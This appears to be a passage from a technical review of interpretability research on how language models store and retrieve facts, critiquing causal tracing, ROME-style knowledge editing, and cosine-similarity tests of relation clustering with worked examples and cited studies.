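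On a standard test of 10,000 facts, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so that figure alone is not very informative. The comparison with RETS showed that ROME's edits also usually carry over to new wordings, which matters more for the hypothesis.

The result supports the claim that a middle MLP layer *can* store an association that works across different wordings. It is weaker evidence that the original fact was stored in that layer, because gradient descent can find a vector that makes later layers produce "Paris" regardless of which part of the model originally supplied "Seattle".

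One example suggests that the model processes an inserted fact differently from one it learned in training. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for inspecting edits, which they used to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, the first token related to South Africa to enter the top ten was "Cape", at layer 39, and "South" became the highest-scoring token three layers later. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the highest-scoring token by layer 24. This is a single case and relies on reading intermediate states with the output matrix, but the result is what one would expect if the edit overrides the old fact instead of replacing it.

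### Whether traces predict where edits work

ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, a choice based on traces averaged across facts, but individual facts vary a good deal. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many had their strongest effects outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If a trace shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its own trace is strong.

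For each fact, the researchers computed two numbers at each of nine layers. The tracing effect was the fraction of the lost probability that returned after they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, using whichever token gave the largest effect. The rewrite score measured how well a ROME edit at that layer worked. If $p$ is the probability of the new, false object before the edit and $p'$ is its probability afterwards, then

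$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

so a score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go.

At layer 6, the correlation between the two numbers was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

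| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, then, the trace adds a tenth of a percentage point.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% presumably reflects poor results at the last layer, and a trace had little left to explain. But this can't fully explain why the traces added so little. The researchers got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases or on neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL. They also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet the traces added at most 3.2 percentage points.

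Edits work at almost any layer, which also weakens the original argument. An edit's success at the layer the trace picked out is therefore little evidence that the fact was stored there.

#### Fact Forcing

An edit that inserts a false fact differs from a trace in several ways, so comparing the two may have been unfair. Hase and colleagues so designed four variants of the edit. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", they edited the model in three of these to make "Spain" less likely, to make it more likely, or to make the model give the answer it had produced under noise. In the fourth, Fact Forcing, they added noise to the subject and edited the weights until the model answered "Spain" anyway. This variant is closest to tracing because it has the same input and goal.

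Traces and edits were clearly related only in Fact Forcing. With fine-tuning as the editing method, the tracing effect explained about 3% more of the variance than the layer alone, compared with at most 1.5% for the other variants. This gain was statistically significant but small, and always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the trace. The variants without noise showed a weaker relationship whatever their target, so the researchers attribute the Fact Forcing result to its noisy input. This suggests that a trace partly measures how the model responds to a damaged subject.

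#### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact during a run, which is a different question from where editing the weights can change the answer. They don't conclude that tracing fails, and they credit it with identifying the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

This reply seems right, but it weakens the storage claim. Meng and colleagues had used editing as a second, independent test of what the traces suggested. If tracing and editing test different things, a successful edit can't confirm the tracing result, and the inference from hidden states to weights loses its main support.

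It is less clear why edits work in so many places. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store it. The two teams disagree about how surprising this is. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that reordering layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues reply that arbitrary swaps do great damage, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream.

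An average trace may still be a useful guide to which layers to edit, even if the trace of a single fact is not. Park and Jo compared average traces with editing success across layers in their diffusion models and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than the traces suggested. Some researchers still choose layers this way. *Moir* (2026), for example, describes an editing method that targets the seven consecutive layers with the largest total effect (layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B), but cautions that these weights don't store facts in isolation.

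### Several routes to the same answer

A trace tests whether restoring a state is enough to recover the answer, not whether the model needs that state. Suppose either of two layers could supply "Seattle" on its own. Restoring either one in a corrupted run would recover the answer, so both would look important, but removing just one from a clean run would not change the answer. If the model needed both layers together, restoring just one would not recover the answer, even though removing either would lose it.

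In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for such alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model and swapped in information about a different subject instead of adding noise.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the experimenters first find the earliest layer at which the model has finished processing the subject. They copy the state of the subject's tokens after a given layer into all later layers and check whether the model still answers "German". They then test which of the layers up to that point can be skipped. Each skipped layer receives the state it would have had if the prompt had been about Bill Gates, while the remaining layers pass Merkel's state directly from one to the next. If the answer is still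 "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. In the researchers' illustration, Merkel's embedding can go straight to layer 4 and then to layer 8, but if it goes straight to layer 5, the model answers "English".

On average, recall of the attribute was complete by about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. The path to that point averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one step. It skipped at least one layer for 33.1% of prompts in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen. Retrieving a fact therefore usually involved several layers, which were not always consecutive.

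When the search allowed paths to finish later, it found another working path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts in each model, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. An edit may succeed because it changes a step the computation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored at that step. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by editing weights.

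The evidence for redundancy is limited because the alternative paths appear when an experimenter intervenes, and the researchers point out that it is unclear whether the model uses them in a normal run. They may be leftovers from training. Their depth also depends on the intervention. In Llama, the alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average when the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's latest state, and at layer 13.93 when they received a copy of Gates's. The experiments therefore show that the model can reach the same answer by different routes, but not that it keeps several copies of the fact. But the search was greedy and tried only two end points, so it probably missed some routes.

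### The same fact in different words

If a trace located the weights that store a fact, rewording the prompt shouldn't move the location much. Benz and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 XL and found that the layer picked out by the trace changed:

| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

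Causal tracing gave layer 18 for one wording of the Space Needle fact and layer 14 for another. Benz and colleagues present these as exploratory examples and note that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. A few prompts can't show how often rewording a fact changes the layer.

The last two prompts in the table are still useful to compare because both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". By the masking rule, every clean state up to "Tower" is identical in the two runs, so the model processes the subject identically in both. If both traces peak at the subject, the four-layer difference must come from how the model uses the subject's states later in the prompt, or from chance differences in the noise. It can't come from a difference in where the weights supply information about the tower.

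Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, studied the effect of wording on a larger scale with a different method. They looked for "knowledge neurons", individual MLP units that contribute strongly to an answer. To find them, they used gradient-based attribution, which estimates each neuron's contribution from how the output responds to changes in its activation. For each fact, they found the neurons for several paraphrases and computed the share that appeared for more than one. Facts with a share below a chosen threshold counted as inconsistent. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all of the three attribution methods used. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but even the facts above it had an average share of under 0.2.

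Chen and colleagues then tried to erase the fact by setting the weights of one paraphrase's neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, this had a success score of 0.34 on the paraphrase itself and only 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all the paraphrases together raised the score on the others to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text). They conclude that for such facts, the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which neurons to use for a given query.

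The low score of 0.34 complicates this conclusion. If erasing a paraphrase's own neurons usually fails, the attribution methods may be missing much of what matters, and noisy methods would also find different neurons for different wordings. Still, noise alone doesn't easily explain the gap between 0.34 and 0.04. For facts above the threshold, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.28 and 0.30.

### The same fact in different tasks

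Two questions about the same fact can also require different operations. A model has to recall the answer to "What is the capital of France?", but it only has to judge a given answer in "Is Paris the capital of France?" Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, investigated whether models use the same weights for both.

Their first experiment followed the training of OLMo-3-7B through 105 saved versions, using 230 facts and six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats draw on one store, a fact the model can recall in one format should also be available in any other format it has learned to handle. The fact was not available when expected in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this, and the figure was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. These results don't rule out a single store, because a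 weakly learned fact could meet the recall threshold in an easy format but not in a harder one.

The more direct evidence comes from an experiment on the components of finished models. For each combination of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask that selects a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons. The set had to meet three conditions:

- **Necessity:** setting the components' outputs to zero ruins the answer.
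- **Sufficiency:** restoring their outputs recovers the answer when placeholders have replaced the subject's name.
- **Specificity:** neither intervention has much effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

They found such sets in all four models tested. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy elsewhere by no more than 8%. Restoring the components recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost through the placeholders.

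This is stronger evidence than a trace because it tests necessity as well as sufficiency and includes attention heads. But the training procedure rewarded masks for being specific, so the result shows that separable sets exist and doesn't show how much else the formats share. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute in ways the masks don't capture. A set could also be part of a route from a common store to one kind of answer, so the fact itself might still be in one place.

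Even whether a set of components was necessary depended on how the model answered. In tests on Gemma-2-9B with the countries of landmarks, removing a set of components reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. By reasoning first, the model could evidently still retrieve many of the facts without components that its direct answers had needed.

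### Editing the object or the relation

A triple has three parts, so an experimenter can edit the same fact in more than one way. To make Manila the twin city of Lyon, they can change the answer to "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is" to "Manila", or change the answer to "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" to "twin city". Logically, both edits should produce the same fact. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

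When ROME edited the relation in GPT-2 XL, the edit succeeded on the relation prompt 99.99% of the time, but the object prompt gave the new fact in only 27.92% of cases. Edits to the object at first seem to work much better across both prompts, scoring 99.93% on the object prompt and 96.12% on the relation prompt.

The second of these scores is misleading. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, contains the same figures and defines success as the new answer being more probable than the old one, by any margin. After edits to the object, the average margin was 97.94 percentage points on the object prompt and 0.17 on the relation prompt. Another editing method changed the object in only 30.45% of cases but still scored 83.42% on the relation. So the edits barely carried over in either direction.

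Wei and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge of entities and knowledge of relations separately. They also traced 1,207 facts with noise on the relation words, found strong effects in the middle attention layers, and infer that attention stores relational knowledge. This inference has the same gap as the original one, since attention could be moving the information instead of storing it. The edits don't establish separate storage either, because the two prompts require different kinds of output, and a model may be unable to use what it has learned for one to produce the other. The result does show that an edit that succeeds on one prompt may have changed little about the fact beyond how the model answers that kind of prompt.

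### Sufficiency under stated conditions

A causal trace supports the claim that a particular state is sufficient under specific conditions. In GPT-2 XL, when strong noise corrupts the subject's embeddings and the rest of the prompt is intact, restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 brings back a substantial part of the lost probability on average. The claim must specify the type of corruption because the MLP peak nearly disappears when the experimenter swaps subjects instead of adding noise. It must also specify the prompt because a paraphrase can move the peak.

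Sufficiency is also a matter of degree. Hochman and colleagues took the subject's state from the point where the model no longer needed to process it and gave this state to all later layers, while the earlier layers received states from a different subject. Llama then failed to produce the right answer for 44.5% of prompts, and Qwen for 56.05%. In these cases, later tokens had also been using the subject's states from earlier layers, so the finished state wasn't enough by itself.

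Testing whether a state is necessary takes the opposite experiment, which replaces the state in a clean run with a corrupted one and checks whether the model loses the answer. If the model keeps the answer, another route may have compensated. If it loses the answer, that run depended on the state, but the experimenter still has to find out which weights produced the state's content.

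## How cosine similarity measures grouping by relation

Relation clustering means that vectors for facts of the same relation type have higher cosine similarity to each other than to vectors for other facts. Testing for it takes only simple arithmetic on the vectors, whereas causal tracing requires an intervention. But the test's result depends on several choices, and factors other than the relation can produce the same pattern.

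### The procedure

There are five common choices for the vector that stands for a fact:

| Vector | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| State at the last subject token | Run the prompt and save the hidden state at "Needle" |
| State at the final prompt token | Run the prompt and save the hidden state at "of" |
| Subject-to-object offset | Subtract the vector for "Space Needle" from the vector for "Seattle" |
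| Probe direction | Train a linear classifier (a probe) to detect the fact from hidden states, and take its weights |
| Weight update | Edit the fact and take the change in the edited matrix |

A probe trained on few examples may find a different direction when it is retrained on a different sample. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six categories of moral content, each with 2,049 parameters but only 64 training examples. To check their stability, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 resampled training sets and counted the original direction as stable if its average cosine similarity with the retrained ones was above 0.8. The same check would work for probes trained on facts.

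Weight updates have a different problem. A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix $u w^T$, where $u$ sets the new output and $w$ picks out the subject. If we write out each matrix as one long vector, the cosine between two edits is

$$\cos\!\left(u_1 w_1^T,\; u_2 w_2^T\right) = \cos(u_1, u_2)\,\cos(w_1, w_2)$$

Two edits that push the output in similar directions (cosine 0.8) for nearly unrelated subjects (cosine 0.1) have an overall cosine of only 0.08, because the two values multiply. Comparing the output directions and the subjects separately is more informative.

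For hidden states, the researcher also has to choose a layer. With a vector $v_i$ and a relation $r_i$ for each fact, the next step is to compute the cosine for every pair and take two averages:

$$W = \text{mean of } \cos(v_i, v_j) \text{ where } r_i = r_j, \qquad B = \text{mean of } \cos(v_i, v_j) \text{ where } r_i \neq r_j$$

The measure of relation clustering is the gap $G = W - B$.

Some gap will appear by chance, so the researcher needs to know how large a gap to expect if the relations made no difference. An ordinary significance test on the pairs would be misleading, because they aren't independent. A hundred facts make 4,950 pairs, and every fact is in 99 of them. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the relation labels among the facts and recomputing $G$ many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. If the researcher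 picked the layer with the largest gap, each shuffle should also use the layer where its own gap is largest, because searching across layers makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance.

The test needs enough items to make a low p-value possible. Reblitz-Richardson used it to check whether the six moral categories fall into two groups of three, as a theory in psychology predicts. Six items allow only ten such splits, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10. Two relations with ten facts each allow 92,378 splits, which is enough.

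### A worked example

Suppose that a model has only three numbers in each hidden state, and that we have two facts about capitals and two about languages:

- Capital facts: (10, 1, 0.2) and (10, 1, −0.2)
- Language facts: (10, −1, 0.2) and (10, −1, −0.2)

The first coordinate is the same for all four facts, the second depends on the relation, and the third distinguishes the two facts within each relation. For the two capital facts, the dot product is 100 + 1 − 0.04 = 100.96 and the product of the lengths is 101.04, so the cosine is 0.999. The average of all four vectors is (10, 0, 0). Subtracting it from each one (centring) leaves (0, 1, 0.2), (0, 1, −0.2) and so on, and the cosines change a great deal:

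| Pair | Raw cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation | 0.999 | 0.923 |
| Different relation, same third coordinate | 0.980 | −0.923 |
| Different relation, different third coordinate | 0.979 | −1 |

Centring increases the gap from 0.019 to 1.88 without changing the facts or the differences between their vectors. Before centring, the large first coordinate hid the grouping.

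The third coordinate barely affects the gap, which after centring would be 2 instead of 1.88 if we set that coordinate to zero. But it is the only coordinate that distinguishes one capital fact from the other, so a model that used these vectors to answer "Paris" for one and "Rome" for the other would have to rely on it. The gap can therefore be large even when little in the vectors distinguishes facts that share a relation. To isolate this difference, we can subtract each relation's own average instead of the overall one. The two facts in each relation then become (0, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0, −0.2), so each capital fact has a cosine of 1 with one of the language facts and −1 with the other capital fact.

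With two relations of equal size, centring always puts their averages on opposite sides of zero, so the negative cosines don't show that the model represents capitals and languages as opposites. With 20 relations spread evenly, the cosine between any two centred averages would be about −0.05.

Centring also depends on the mix of facts. If 90 of 100 facts were about capitals, the overall average would be 0.8 on the second coordinate, close to the capital facts. After centring, the two kinds of capital fact would become (0, 0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0.2, −0.2), with a cosine of 0 instead of 0.923. It is safer to use equal numbers of facts per relation, or to subtract the average of the relation averages.

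### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

The shared first coordinate in the example is an extreme case of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to share a common direction. Its strength varies a lot between models. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran 10,000 prompts from a Wikipedia dataset through three models and compared the last-token states of different prompts. The average cosine was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, with little variation across layers. A cosine of 0.5 between same-relation prompts would therefore be above average for Llama but below average for Pythia.

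*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) corrects for the average cosine between randomly sampled words at each layer by subtracting it. This helps when interpreting a single average such as $W$, but it doesn't change the gap between $W$ and $B$, because the same number is subtracted from both. Centring the vectors before computing the cosines does change the gap, as in the example.

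However, centring removes only what all the vectors share. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits each cosine into one contribution per dimension, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, and reports that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the total. In the example, the first coordinate contributes 0.99 of every raw cosine. Suppose it also varied for a reason unrelated to the relation, and was 11 for one fact of each relation and 9 for the other. After centring, it would be 1 or −1, as large as the relation coordinate, and the gap would fall from 1.88 to 0.47. Grouping the facts by the first coordinate would then give a larger gap (0.53) than grouping them by relation.

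The usual corrections for dominant dimensions are to drop them or to divide every dimension by its standard deviation. However, dividing also enlarges small dimensions. In the original example, it would make the third coordinate as large as the second, and the same-relation cosine would drop from 0.923 to 0. A result is more convincing if the gap appears both with and without these corrections.

A word's frequency can also affect its cosines. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a cosine about 0.01 lower, and using the same word form in both cases was associated with a cosine 0.056 higher. The frequency effect is small for one doubling, but a word a thousand times as common as another is about ten doublings more frequent, which would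 lower the cosine by about 0.1. This could matter when comparing a relation whose subjects are famous countries with one whose subjects are obscure people.

### Shared wording and shared answers

Prompts for the same relation usually end in the same words. If every capital prompt ends in "has its capital in" and every language prompt in "has the official language", their states at the final token may group by wording even if the model has no representation of the relation itself.

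*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows how strong such cues can be, using reasoning problems and factual questions instead of relations. In Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction in the states at the final prompt token separated 200 prompts of each kind with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier given only the words in the prompts reached 96%. In an earlier version of the dataset, prompt length alone gave about 96.5%, which fell to 65% after Nabi matched the two groups for length. The direction may well reflect the kind of task, but its high accuracy is weak evidence for this when the words alone do almost as well.

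One control is to write several prompts for each relation and compute $W$ only from pairs with different wordings. The comparison for $B$ should include pairs that share most of their words but not their relation, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is". This can't separate wording from relation completely, because a prompt specifies its relation through its words. But if "is in the city of" and "can be visited by travelling to" produce similar states, shared words are an unlikely explanation.

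Relations also tend to differ in answer type. Capitals are cities and official languages are languages, so vectors that contain information about the coming answer may group by answer type. A researcher can test for this by comparing relations with the same answer type, such as "capital of" and "born in the city of". If facts from the two relations are as similar to each other as facts from the same relation, the grouping reflects answer type rather than relation. The permutation test can also control for answer type by shuffling labels only among facts that share one. If every relation has its own answer type, this shuffle isn't possible, and the data can't distinguish grouping by relation from grouping by answer type.

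Offsets have the same problem. The offset from France to Paris contains roughly the difference between a typical city and a typical country, and so does the offset for "largest city of". Repeated answers also raise similarity. If two musicians and "trumpet" have unrelated vectors of equal length, the offsets from each musician to "trumpet" have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain the vector for "trumpet". Pairs with the same subject or object therefore shouldn't count towards either average.

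Research on older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, ran into similar difficulties with analogies. To complete "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to ...", researchers add the offset Greece − Athens to Baghdad and look for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested how much success depends on the offset and found that the method often worked because the right answer was already close to the third word (here, Baghdad). For plurals such as "bananas", choosing the third word's nearest neighbour without using the offset was correct 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still correct 45% of the time.

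Comparing offsets directly is a cleaner test, and it can show much weaker grouping. Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, used 19 sets of word embeddings and found average cosines between offsets of only 0.05 to 0.11, which they describe as comparable to those of randomly sampled tokens. They could still separate a relation's subjects from its objects with a flat boundary, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary helped predict the objects. Low cosines between offsets therefore don't rule out a common direction for the relation. But that direction may mainly represent the class of answers, such as capital cities, which raises the problem of answer type again.

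### A limit at the last subject token

When the subject comes first, cosine similarity at the last subject token has a stricter limit that no control can remove. Because of the masking rule, the hidden state at "France" is the same in "France has its capital in" and "France has the official language", so two facts with different relations have identical vectors at that token.

We can work out exactly what this does to the gap. Take $n$ subjects, ask about the same two relations for each, and let $m$ be the average cosine between the states of two different subjects. Pairs with the same relation always have different subjects, so $W = m$. There are $n^2$ pairs with different relations, of which $n$ have the same subject and therefore a cosine of 1. This gives

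$$B = \frac{n \cdot 1 + n(n-1)\,m}{n^2} = m + \frac{1-m}{n}, \qquad G = W - B = -\frac{1-m}{n}$$

With 50 countries and $m = 0.6$, the gap is −0.008. Under the masking rule, the gap cannot be positive in any layer of any model, however well the model has learned the facts.

A positive gap at this token is therefore possible only if the relations have different subjects. For instance, "plays instrument" facts are about musicians and "capital of" facts are about countries, and a model could easily have similar states for all musicians. Such a gap reflects the kind of subject, not the relation in the prompt. It may still be a real and interesting pattern, especially if the model adds likely attributes to the subject's state, as Geva and colleagues found. The middle-layer site that causal tracing finds in GPT-2 XL is at this same token, so vectors taken from there for subject-first prompts can't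 show how the model represents the relation asked about.

The vector at the subject token can reflect the relation only if the relation comes earlier in the prompt, as in "The capital of France is" but not "France has its capital in". If a dataset mixes these wordings, the researcher needs to separate them before interpreting a gap in cosine similarity at that token. At the final prompt token, the vector can reflect the relation in either wording because the model has processed both the subject and the relation.

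### Whether cosine depends on the coordinates

A more basic objection is that a model's coordinates may be arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the third coordinate in the example by 5 and divide every weight that the next step applies to it by 5. If the next step only multiplies the vector by its weights, its output doesn't change. But the centred vectors for the capital facts are now (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine has fallen from 0.923 to 0. With a factor of 25 it would be −0.923. If two versions of a model make identical predictions but have different cosines, we can't learn how the model works from the cosines.

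Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that this happens in simple models of the kind used for recommending products. The model approximates a table $X$ of users and items by $XAB^T$, and the rows of $B$ are the vectors for the items. For any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal,

$$(AD)\,(BD^{-1})^T = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^T = AB^T$$

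so $D$ changes the item vectors and their cosines but not the predictions. Whether training picks out a particular $D$ depends on how it penalises large weights. If the penalty applies to the product $AB^T$, every choice of $D$ is equally good. In one version of the model, there is even a choice that gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar problems or worse, but their proofs and simulations cover only linear ones.

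Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make a related argument about a language model's output. The probability of a word $y$ after a text $x$ depends on the dot product of a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for the word. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-T}\lambda(x)$ leaves all these dot products unchanged. The training objective depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it does not favor one set of coordinates over another.

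Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", which makes two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as gender (male or female) and language (English or French). *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives a form that multiplies each word's vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary, and then takes dot products as usual. The multiplication, called whitening, gives the word vectors the same variance in every direction.

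A cosine near zero after whitening is weak evidence that a model has learned to keep two concepts apart. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.025 for GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of research, repeated experiments from a follow-up by Park's group with made-up categories of unrelated words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories looked nearly orthogonal too, and so did categories built from random, untrained word vectors. Words for joy were also close to orthogonal to sadness, though one might expect them to point away from it.

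#### What normalisation rules out

The coordinate objection has much less force for the residual stream, because a transformer does more to these vectors than multiply them by weights. Before each attention or MLP layer, many current models apply RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}}$$

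Models usually multiply the result by a learned scale for each coordinate, but these scales can be multiplied into the next layer's weights without changing the output.

A rotation $Q$ doesn't change a vector's length, so $\text{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$. We can therefore rotate everything the layers write to the residual stream and reverse the rotation wherever they read from it. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing models, relies on this. A general invertible matrix lacks this property, as *DOTResize* (2025) notes. If we stretch the third coordinate by 5, a vector along it becomes five times as long, while a vector along the first coordinate keeps its length. The stretch therefore changes the normalisation's divisor by different factors for different vectors, and no fixed matrix in the next layer can undo this for all of them.

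A linear change of coordinates can pass through the normalisation only if it changes the length of every vector by the same factor. Only rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and combinations of these do that, and they all preserve cosine. So the freedom that Steck and colleagues found in linear models, and that Park and colleagues found at the output, isn't an exact symmetry of the residual stream. The cosine between two residual-stream vectors is therefore well defined in a way that the cosine between two item vectors may not be.

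Rotations do affect one of the earlier controls, dropping or rescaling individual coordinates. A rotation can spread a dominant dimension over many coordinates without changing any cosine, so this control gives different results in two equivalent versions of the same model. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models in this way to remove extreme values before storing their numbers with four bits each. Removing the directions with the most variance (the leading principal components) doesn't have this problem, and neither does centring.

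#### Where the objection still applies

Some models, including GPT-2 XL, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries before rescaling it. Adding the same number to every entry therefore makes no difference to the model, but it can greatly change the cosine between two vectors. The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) have a cosine of −1. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 9, 10) and (9, 11, 10), which have a cosine of 0.987. Subtracting each vector's average before computing the cosine removes this effect. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that LayerNorm is equivalent to this subtraction followed by RMS normalisation, apart from learned scales and offsets, so the argument about rotations then applies.

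The objection applies almost fully inside attention heads. A head scores a position by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the other position. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that stretching the keys in any direction and shrinking the queries to match leaves every score unchanged. Some models encode positions by rotating parts of the queries and keys, which restricts the possible changes, but the cosines can still vary. If a researcher finds that keys cluster by relation, the clustering may be a property of one particular set of weights rather than of what the model computes.

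Yao and colleagues also distinguish between probe weights and offsets. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but under a change of coordinates $A$, an offset $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe's weights $w$ must become $A^{-T}w$ to give the same readings. The two rules coincide for rotations, so comparing a probe with an offset by cosine is reasonable in the residual stream. Elsewhere, the comparison needs separate justification.

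Cosine similarity gives every direction the same weight, but the next layer may not. The two capital facts have a centred cosine of 0.923, but a layer whose weights multiply the third coordinate by 50 would still produce very different outputs for them. A high cosine therefore doesn't establish that the model treats two facts alike; testing that requires an intervention.

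## What the geometry of relations looks like

The most direct test for relation clustering compares cosines between vectors from the same relation with cosines between vectors from different relations. Most research on the geometry of relations measures something slightly different, such as how well a linear map takes subjects to objects or how easily a classifier can tell relations apart. Researchers also take their vectors from different parts of the model, so two results that seem to conflict may not be about the same thing.

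### Similarity between relations across layers

Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, compared relations at every layer of Llama-2-70B. They used PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions written from fact triples, and kept the seven relations with enough questions at every level of popularity: place of birth, genre, producer, director, screenwriter, composer and author. For each pair of relations, they averaged the cosines between 50 questions about one and 50 about the other.

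Similarity was high for every pair of relations in the early layers. It fell with depth and varied more between pairs, then rose again for all pairs in the last layers. The five relations that link a creative work to a person, such as director and author, stayed closer to each other than to place of birth or genre.

Similarity between relations doesn't establish clustering, because similarity within relations might change in the same way. If both averages fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the vectors would have become more varied without grouping by relation. The closeness of the five creative relations is better evidence of grouping, but they all have works as subjects and people as answers, so the grouping may come from those types. Shared wording within each relation may also contribute, because every prompt started with the same instruction and 16 solved examples of its own relation.

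The choice of vector adds another complication. Bajpai and colleagues didn't compare hidden states. They compared up-projections, which are intermediate vectors inside the MLP layers. In Llama-2, an MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{down}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

where SiLU is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $W_{up}x$ is the up-projection. Rescaling an entry of $W_{up}x$ and reversing the change in $W_{down}$ would alter the cosines but not the layer's output, so the objection about arbitrary coordinates applies to these vectors. Bajpai and colleagues interpret these cosines as the similarity of the facts that the model retrieves, which is a strong reading of a vector that the layer has yet to turn into an output.

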